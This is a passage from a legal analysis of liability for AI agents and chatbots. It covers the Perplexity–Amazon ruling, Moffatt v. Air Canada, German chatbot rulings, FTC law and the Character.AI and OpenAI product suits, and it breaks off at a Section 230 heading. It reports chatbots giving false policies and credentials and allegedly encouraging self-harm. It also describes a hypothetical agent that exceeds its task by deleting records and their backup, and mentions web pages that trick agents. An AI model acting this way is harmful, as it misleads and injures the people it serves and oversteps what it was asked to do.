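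This is Amazon's best argument, but a shopper who asks for paper towels has still asked the agent to buy them somewhere. If she has saved her Amazon login in the browser, she has little reason to be surprised that it shops there. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request on September 10.

The ruling is less secure for agents that run on the developer's own machines. Wu points out that the industry is moving toward such agents, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on its own virtual computer. The table shows the scope of the cases.

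| How the software works | What contacts the other company's servers | Does the software's maker "access" them? |
|---|---|---|
| BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users | The user's browser | No, according to a California trial judge (2022) |
| Comet's Assistant looks for an item on Amazon at the user's request | The user's browser | Probably not (Ninth Circuit, 2026) |
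| The Assistant gets a general order and picks the shop | The user's browser | Amazon says yes; the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case |
| An agent shops from a virtual computer that its developer runs | The developer's servers | Undecided |
| Power's systems caused messages to go out on Facebook | Power's servers | The Ninth Circuit assumed so (2016) |

A test based on agency law would work better for the fourth row. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr 2026), written before the decision, proposes that someone who borrows a password has the account holder's authorization only while acting as the account holder's legal agent. Kerr compares the borrower to an employee whose boss has given him a house key to feed the pets. Wu applies a similar idea to AI. A developer whose agent does what the user asked would presumptively share the user's right to be on the site, wherever the software ran,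 and would lose that right by using the session for its own purposes.

Wu's test also addresses Lee's worry that a developer can steer a shopping agent toward retailers that pay the developer. A developer that used a customer's login to collect prices for its own database would fail the test even if every request came from the customer's laptop. Proof is difficult because the shop cannot see what the user asked for. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests its servers receive and get the rest of the evidence from the developer during a lawsuit. That would be workable for a company like Amazon but hard for a small shop such as a florist.

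Neither test resolves cases where an agent enters a system that nobody asked it to enter, because the law requires intentional access and there may be no person who intended it.

### What is left for shops and users

Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue users under the hacking laws if they are the ones who access its site. Amazon would probably lose, because users have valid accounts and passwords, and *Van Buren* treats authorization as a gate that is either up or down. But users still face some risk, because that decision left open whether limits written into a contract can count as gates.

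Contract is the more obvious route. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms let Amazon close the account of a customer who uses a forbidden AI agent on its site, although Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant. Amazon has spent heavily on suing Perplexity but may be reluctant to punish its own customers.

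A developer can also lose a case over a website's terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that scraping public data was not unauthorized access under the hacking law. But LinkedIn later won on its user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to ban AI agents expressly in their terms, require clear consent to those terms, and record every attempt to block an agent.

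Amazon has since moved in this direction. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon can show that they did, the August ruling would lose its main factual support. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice telling customers that unauthorized agents violate its Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes both moves as relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

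Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Customers can reasonably worry about these things, but a ban in a retailer's terms applies however careful an agent is.

### What the ruling rewards

In light of the case, Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit, and Cooley warns that agents that do not go through the user's computer carry more risk.

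Running an agent on the user's device does not make it safer. Comet still sends screenshots to Perplexity. An agent in the user's own browser may also be able to use every account she is logged in to, so a malicious web page that tricks it could do more damage than one that tricks an agent on an isolated virtual computer. Developers now have a legal reason to run agents on the user's device rather than on a virtual computer, whatever their engineers think of the security.

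A better incentive is to keep the user in command. A developer that wants to show that the user chose to enter Amazon can ask her to name the shop and approve the purchase. Approval would also protect the woman in the earlier example from paying $400 for boots when her limit was $150. But the legal benefit comes mainly from a record that she agreed to visit the shop, and a developer could get that from one box ticked during installation without ever showing her the price before she pays.

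The question the court left open about control could discourage some precautions. A developer protects users by monitoring its agent, refusing dangerous steps and stopping purchases that look wrong. A retailer could cite all of these as evidence that the developer controlled the agent and was the real actor. No court has used safety measures against a developer in this way, and a judge could sensibly distinguish vetoing bad actions from deciding to access a particular retailer's site. Until a court draws that distinction, developers have some reason to supervise their agents less closely, or at least to say less about it.

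The access test also gives developers no reason to tell a shop that it is dealing with an AI agent. Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant did not change who accessed the site. A shop that could recognize an agent might ask for a second confirmation on an expensive order or make sure the customer saw its "no returns" notice. It could also block the agent, as Amazon wanted to do, so a developer gains little by identifying its agent unless the shop promises to let it in.

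## Air Canada's chatbot and the law of consumer deception

A chatbot on a business's own website is the business's tool, so under the reasoning of the Perplexity ruling, the business would be responsible for it. The best-known ruling that held a business responsible for its chatbot came from a Canadian tribunal in February 2024, in a dispute over plane fares.

### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already traveled could still get the lower fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and asked for the refund. The airline refused because its policy did not cover trips already taken. An employee admitted that the chatbot had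 used "misleading words" but pointed out that the answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

Moffatt brought a small claim against Air Canada in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". "Separate legal entity" is Rivers's description, and the decision does not show that Air Canada used the phrase. The argument would have been weak even if a person had given the advice, since an employer is usually liable for what its staff tell customers.

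Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance cost them money. Rivers held that an airline owes its customers such a duty, and that Air Canada was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether on a fixed page or in a chat. He saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one part against another.

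The tribunal calculated that the two flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate, and awarded the difference, $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Courts have little obligation to follow the decision because the tribunal is not a court. It hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It was my chatbot, not me*. An employee represented Air Canada and offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how the company had tested it, so Rivers had almost no basis for judging whether the airline had taken reasonable care. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them. A better-prepared company could make the case closer, particularly if its terms covered the point.

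A US passenger would face a different obstacle, because the Airline Deregulation Act bars most state consumer claims about fares. The Supreme Court held in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) that passengers can still sue an airline for breaking its own promises, so the passenger would probably have to argue that the chatbot's answer was a promise. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision by June 2026.

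### German courts on chatbots and search summaries

German judges have reached similar results in larger cases. Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, had a website chatbot that described its two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as specialists in aesthetic medicine. Both men are doctors but have no specialist qualification. A consumer association sued under the law against unfair competition, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims.

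Aesthetify said that the chatbot worked largely on its own. The judges replied that the company could instruct it, citing the chatbot's standing instructions and a keyword filter on its answers. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court therefore treated the answers as the company's own conduct, not as the acts of a third party it had failed to supervise. The court used the filter, a safety measure, as evidence of control, something developers of shopping agents may fear after the Perplexity ruling. But the filter probably made little difference, since any business that can write its chatbot's instructions has influence over it.

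On May 28 a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. A search for the name of a publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a summary that began "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The publisher complained on February 2, and a search eight days later still produced much the same text.

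German law normally makes a search engine liable only after it learns of an obvious violation, because it cannot check every page it lists. LG München I (2026) held that the summary was Google's own statement. Google had arranged the material in its own words, and some of the claims appeared in none of the sources. The publisher could not have sued the people who wrote those sources, because they had never made the claims. The court added that Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone.

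Google argued that users know to check the links. The court answered, much as Rivers had, that being able to check a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. It added that the feature would be far less useful if people had to verify every answer.

The order is an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and it rests on a company's right to its reputation, not on consumer law. Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Vetrugno (2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*) sees the German cases as converging on liability, but that seems premature. Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand the results as summaries of other people's websites (Grünecker, 2026, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*).

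| Ruling | Whose AI | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia tribunal, February 2024 | Air Canada's chatbot | Negligent misrepresentation | $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees |
| Hamm, May 2026 | A beauty company's chatbot | Unfair competition | Order to stop; appeal allowed |
| Munich, May 2026 | Google's search summaries | Corporate reputation | Interim order to stop; Google planned to appeal |
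| Berlin, June 2026 | A search engine's AI results | Trademark and unfair competition | Claims rejected |

DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots. That describes the German injunctions accurately, since they require no fault, but a customer seeking compensation will often have to prove carelessness.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

The broadest US consumer protection law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. It mentions no specific technology, so judges do not need to extend it to cover a chatbot. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank usually wary of regulation, agrees that AI products have no exemption.

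A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. It can mislead through an express claim, an implied claim or an omission. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh the injury. A chatbot's false statement of a refund policy easily fits the deception test. If an agent empties a customer's bank account and its maker made no misleading claim, the case would have to fit the unfairness test.

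Neither test depends on what the company intended. In *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), the Supreme Court ruled against companies that sold yellow pine as "white pine", some of them perhaps innocently at first, because buyers were entitled to the wood they had ordered. Section 5 is therefore useful for AI, since companies usually don't intend their chatbots to invent policies.

Fault matters more when the FTC seeks money. Since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency can no longer use its injunction power to get refunds for consumers directly in court. Unless a company has broken a specific rule, the FTC generally has to win an administrative case and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.

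Consumers cannot sue under section 5. Congress gave enforcement to the Commission, and in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973), a case about painkiller advertising, a federal appeals court refused to let consumers bring their own suits because it thought they would interfere with the agency's power to choose its cases. Section 5 also exempts airlines, which answer to the Transportation Department, so the FTC could not have taken up a complaint like Moffatt's.

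### State consumer laws and private suits

States filled the gap with their own consumer protection laws, many of which copy the wording of section 5 and direct judges to follow the FTC's interpretations. State attorneys general enforce these laws, and nearly every state also lets consumers sue. Under New York's law, a successful plaintiff gets at least $50, and the judge may award lawyers' fees.

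Massachusetts offers one answer to the dispute over warning letters in website cases. A consumer must usually send the business a written demand 30 days before suing. If the business makes a reasonable offer, the consumer cannot win more than that offer. If it refuses the demand in bad faith, it risks double or triple damages and must pay the consumer's lawyer. The rule gives the business a chance to correct its mistake and a reason to take the letter seriously.

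Under these laws, class actions are more likely over what a company claimed about its AI than over what the AI told a particular person. A wrong answer costs one customer a few hundred dollars, so a lawyer would want to combine many such claims. An advertisement is the same for everyone, but a chatbot gives different people different answers, so a judge may decide that each customer's conversation needs separate examination.

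State attorneys general can sue without certifying a class. Utah, Texas and Arkansas have sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, for presenting its My AI chatbot as safe for young users. The complaints allege that My AI gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from parents, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

### What the FTC has done about AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases have concerned allegedly exaggerated claims about products. The agency alleged that DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias, and the FTC accused Evolv of overstating how well its scanners could find weapons. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but it was 53 percent accurate in a test. The accessiBe order over website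 widgets also concerned product claims. All of the companies settled, so no judge decided whether the allegations were true.

The FTC's case against Rytr was more ambitious. It objected to the company's tool for writing customer reviews because users could produce thousands of fake ones, and Rytr agreed in December 2024 to stop offering it. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He later became chairman, and in December 2025 the Commission set the order aside, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. When only one agency can enforce a law, enforcement can change a good deal with the agency's leadership, even if the law's text and the courts' interpretation of it stay the same.

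On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a new theory in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which argues that AI companies promise, at least implicitly, that their systems will give accurate and objective answers. A company that deliberately steers its system toward undisclosed ideological or other aims may therefore be deceiving its users. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the proposal is generally less concerned with "hallucinations", false answers that result from the technology's limits.

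The proposal also supports the White House's campaign against state AI laws. President Trump had ordered the FTC to explain when section 5 preempts, or displaces, state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs. The main target was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed and replaced by the time the proposal appeared. Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, considers the preemption argument weak because a company could obey both laws by disclosing what it had changed, and that objection is hard to answer.

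Moriarty's criticism of the deception theory is less decisive. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the Commission refused to treat every sale as an implied promise of safety, because almost any silence would then be deceptive. But AI companies do make statements about accuracy, and a user who asks for the best boots under $150 reasonably expects an agent to look for them. Moriarty points out that the theory could cover hidden favoritism in product recommendations, which is what worries Lee about shopping agents.

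The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), joined by eight other groups, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. So did the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which called it a "legally unsupported attempt" to expand the agency's power. The libertarian Cato Institute shared the FTC's concern about state laws and free speech but urged restraint in using section 5. Comments closed on July 31. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even if adopted, the statement would not be binding, since a policy statement is the weakest of the agency's tools, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* points out.

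### When software makes the contract

Section 5 deals with misleading people, but whether a purchase by an AI agent binds its user is a question of contract law, one of the few areas where legislators addressed software agents in advance. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law, has been in force for years in nearly every state, and New York has a separate law. Congress passed a similar statute, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000.

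The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) and the federal E-SIGN Act both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Under UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they had done or read the terms. Under E-SIGN, courts can't reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". UETA's official comments describe electronic agents as tools. They also say that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition.

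So the woman whose agent ordered the $400 boots probably has a contract with the shop. If the agent is legally a tool, she can't argue that it exceeded its authority, and the shop saw an ordinary order from her account. The Ninth Circuit's view of the Assistant as the user's tool would support the shop.

UETA's rule for errors fits her case badly. It lets an individual cancel an order that resulted from their own mistake in dealing with a shop's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The buyer must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have used them. The rule covers someone who types 10 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. The woman made no such mistake, because her agent chose the boots. If a court counted the agent's mistake as hers, it would probably also count the confirmation page that the agent clicked through as her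 chance to correct it.

The general law of mistake would help her if the shop had reason to know of the error, perhaps because she had sent her limit with the order. It also protects businesses. In 2023 a user coaxed a California car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The chatbot was the dealer's electronic agent, but no sensible buyer could have thought the price was real.

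Her credit card may not protect her either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but it defines that as use by another person without authority. The agent is software, not a person, and she gave it the card. That leaves the agent's developer, whose terms of service probably limit what she can recover.

### A notice that only the agent read

The shop's "no returns" notice raises a separate problem. UETA suggests that the term binds the woman even if she never saw it, because a contract can form without any person knowing or reviewing its terms. A court might hesitate to enforce it, because judges usually enforce online terms only when the site displayed them clearly enough for an ordinary user to notice, a test they developed for people looking at screens.

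Some statutes require a business to give consumers certain information in writing, such as the terms of a loan. E-SIGN allows an electronic version only if the consumer has agreed to it in a way that reasonably shows they can open the document. A box ticked by an AI agent is weak evidence of that. A lender that relied on the agent's click would therefore be taking a risk that a shop selling boots would not, since the shop has no such disclosures to make.

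Under section 5, the question is whether the shop's conduct was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A clear notice next to the price would probably satisfy the law, even if the buyer's agent failed to pass it on, because the shop did nothing misleading. The result should be different if a shop hides text in its page that only software can detect and that falsely tells agents the boots are the cheapest available. That claim reaches the woman through her agent's recommendation, and she loses money.

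Agency law would give a simpler answer if the agent were human, because it normally treats a principal as knowing what a legal agent learned on the job. Applying that rule to software would encourage users to choose agents that report important terms, but it would be harsh on users who cannot tell which agents do.

### Accuracy, disclaimers and small claims

After Moffatt, a company could make its chatbot quote the approved refund policy and pass unclear questions to an employee, or it could leave the chatbot alone and pay the few customers who complain. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year, each of them loses $650, and one in a hundred brings a claim. The customers lose $650,000 in total, and the company pays about $8,100 if each award matches Moffatt's. Counting only these payouts, improving the chatbot would save the company money only if it cost less than $8,100 a year.

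An even cheaper choice is a line under the chat window warning that answers may be wrong. The Munich court noted that Google's summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a warning might have helped Google a little. But the judges' main reasoning, and Rivers's, suggests that a general warning would not excuse a specific false statement. The FTC's proposal requires disclosures prominent enough to change what consumers expect, and rules out burying them in terms of service. Customers can act on a notice such as "this assistant cannot tell you our refund policy", but a warning attached to every answer will soon become easy to ignore.

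A company can also fix only the answer it was sued over. After the complaint, Aesthetify switched off its chatbot and adjusted it to respond neutrally to questions about specialist status. That corrected the false claim, but a chatbot that made up one qualification may make up something else, and a customer will probably be the next to notice.

For an agent that buys things, a hard spending limit that the model cannot override would be a better safeguard than any warning, but the law gives developers a rather weak reason to build one. If a developer advertises that its agent never exceeds a budget, a customer whose agent bought the $400 boots would have a good claim under state consumer law. If the developer promises nothing and its terms put the risk on users, the claim would be much harder to win. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise dropping the promise, even if the engineers could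 keep it.

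## Garcia v. Character Technologies: product liability for a chatbot

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over a chatbot app after her son's suicide. Under product liability, a branch of tort law, a manufacturer can owe damages to a person injured by a defective product, even if that person never bought it and the manufacturer made no promises about it. By contrast, a customer whose AI agent buys the wrong boots may have no claim unless the developer promised something about the agent.

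### The app and the allegations

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built LaMDA, a conversational AI model, as engineers at Google. Google refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left to found Character Technologies. Their app, Character.AI, offers chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and professionals such as therapists. Until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and up.

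Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, suspected social media was the cause. He died by suicide in February 2024.

That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. These facts come from her complaint, which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized in her *Order* (2025), and were never tested at trial.

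### What makes a product defective

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as one soda bottle with flawed glass. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, so every unit is dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they could have avoided. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to show that the maker was careless.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. For example, someone who loses a finger to a table saw might show that a $20 guard would have prevented the injury without making the saw much harder to use. Under the older test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer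 would expect.

State law determines what each side has to prove. Texas requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer alternative existed. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in California can either use the consumer test or show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

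Product liability applies only to products, and software was long hard to classify as one. Companies license it instead of selling it, programmers often write it to order, and much of what it delivers is information, which judges have generally kept out of product liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a reference book about mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, partly because strict liability might deter authors from publishing. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

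### Design and content

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product. Judge Conway found that courts were split on whether social media platforms are products. She drew on a Florida case in which a crash victim blamed the Lyft app for distracting a driver. The judge in that case had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not the ideas in it.

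Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia objected to the chatbots' remarks about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages or let them report problems or block indecent content, and that its chatbots had human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app."

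She let most of the claims proceed, including design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. On negligence, she reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at Garcia. She postponed deciding whether the founders could be sued in Florida.

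Eric Goldman, the law professor who compared the Perplexity case with ticket bots, thinks her distinction is illusory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves expression. This objection is strong against the claim about mannerisms, because a stutter is both a feature and part of the chatbot's message to the user, but much weaker against the claim about a missing report button.

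Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic sites, which weakens that argument, at least for sexual content.

### The free speech defense

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the chatbots' words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once relied on its customers' rights to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She doubted that it reflected a person's expressive choice, and cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt about AI that moderates social media.

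Goldman replies that words strung together are plainly speech and that only the speaker's identity is uncertain. He has the better argument, because the right that Conway recognized belongs to the listener, who can get ideas from a text whoever or whatever produced it. A ruling that the output is speech might not have ended the case, however, because a missing safety feature might still be open to challenge. CDT and EFF, two digital rights groups, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), but the case settled without an appeals court ruling on the question.

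### Google as a parts supplier

The claims against Google matter for AI agents because many agents run on another company's model. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building the component into a product and so made the product defective.

Conway wrote that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the app's underlying model at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing. Conway held that these allegations were enough. Google said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

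Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for their products. That reading seems too broad, since Conway relied on a close and unusual relationship between the companies. A plaintiff would have a much weaker argument against a company that only licensed its model in the ordinary way, and a weaker one still against a company that published its model for anyone to download.

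Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. The evidence that Google knew was that its own employees had studied the dangers of its models and warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. Using such research as evidence could discourage companies from studying their own systems, as could the dispute over Workday's bias tests. Goldman points out that Google might have answered at trial that the developers had since fixed the problems.

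### A settlement and a bankruptcy

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court papers did not disclose the terms.

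No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and lawyers disagree about what she decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. Both are partly right, because her answer depended on whether each claim concerned the app's design.

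In October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy and said it would seek a buyer. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023. Large damages deter a startup less if it may not survive to pay them, which gives plaintiffs one reason to sue a wealthy supplier too.

### An agent that deletes a clinic's records

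Suppose a small medical clinic subscribes to an AI agent and asks it to merge duplicate patient records. The agent deletes 12,000 records by mistake, then deletes the backup because it mistakes it for another duplicate.

The clinic should find it easier than Garcia did to show that the agent is a product. Deleting a file expresses no idea, and a standard subscription that thousands of businesses buy looks more like a mass-produced good than custom programming. The developer would still argue that its agent is a service.

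The clinic could argue that the developer should have trained a better model. That is hard to prove because, as the National Law Review article notes, usually nobody can trace a model's output to a particular piece of programming. The clinic could more easily propose changes to the software around the model. The developer could have kept deleted records recoverable for 30 days, denied the agent access to backups, or made it ask before deleting more than 100 records. An expert could test each change by running the same task many times with and without it.

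The cost of the change matters too. Suppose the developer has 10,000 business customers, and each year the agent destroys the records of ten of them, at an average cost of $60,000 each. Thirty-day recovery costs $12 per customer, or $120,000, and prevents most of the $600,000 in losses. On those figures, recovery would be a reasonable alternative design. A confirmation prompt would be cheaper to build, but it would interrupt the work, and staff who approve fifty prompts a day may stop reading them.

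In Texas the clinic would have to prove all this. In California, once the clinic showed that the design caused the loss, the developer would have to justify leaving out the recovery feature. The California rule suits AI agents better, because the developer has the logs and the test results.

The clinic might still lose in either state because of the economic loss rule. A buyer whose only loss is financial generally cannot sue in tort over a defective product and must rely on the contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, the Supreme Court reasoned that buyers and sellers can bargain over the risk that a product will not work and set a price that reflects it. The woman with the $400 boots would face the same obstacle.

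The rule has an exception for damage to other property, so the clinic would argue that its records were separate from the agent. The law is unsettled on whether electronic data counts as property for this purpose. The developer would reply that losing data is the kind of risk that a contract for record-keeping software should cover. The developer's contract probably also caps what the clinic can recover. Jake Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss from Air Canada because negligent misrepresentation is an exception to the usual limits.

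An injured patient would have a much stronger claim. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin because the record of a patient's allergy has disappeared. The patient suffers a physical injury and never agreed to the developer's terms. The developer would blame the doctor for not asking about allergies, but it could not rely on the economic loss rule. It could therefore owe millions of dollars for one patient's injury but very little for ten clinics' files ruined by the same defect.

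### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the newer chatbot suits are against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025. They rely on the consumer test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Seven more suits followed that November. Five of the eight cases concern a death, and the people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

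The seven later plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent on it. They point to its memory of intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to agree with users. Conway allowed design claims of this kind. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the plaintiffs' request to coordinate twelve cases before one judge. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and a bank suing over another death opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) paused all the cases until a trial judge took over.

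| Suit | Allegation | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, federal court, Florida | Chatbot app contributed to a boy's suicide | Most claims allowed in 2025; settled January 2026 |
| *Raine* and others, California state court | ChatGPT caused deaths and psychological harm | Twelve cases coordinated, February 2026; more filed in October |
| Soelberg estate, federal court, California | ChatGPT fed delusions before a murder-suicide | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit because of a similar state case, April 2026 |
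| Stalking victim, California state court | ChatGPT helped an ex-boyfriend plan threats | Judge kept his account blocked, April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting, federal court, Florida | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack | OpenAI asked for dismissal, October 2026 |
| Epilepsy death, California state court | ChatGPT gave dangerous advice on medication | Filed October 2026 |

The OpenAI rulings in the table concern procedure or temporary protection. In the Soelberg case, Courthouse News reported that Judge Richard Seeborg accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law" on when a federal court should give way to a state one, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. In the stalking case, the judge also ordered OpenAI, which had already suspended the ex-boyfriend's account, to give the woman's lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account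 of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in a chatbot injury case as of early December 2026.

The Florida shooting suits could bring an early ruling on the main question. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The second argument is strong if ChatGPT only supplied facts that were easy to find elsewhere, but weaker if ChatGPT helped a user develop a plan. The epilepsy suit is closer to the mushroom case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication. A book cannot tailor a schedule to one reader, and this difference may persuade a court to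 treat a chatbot differently from a publisher.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write that the main charge is that OpenAI made false claims of safety. Iowa adds a count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

### Section 230

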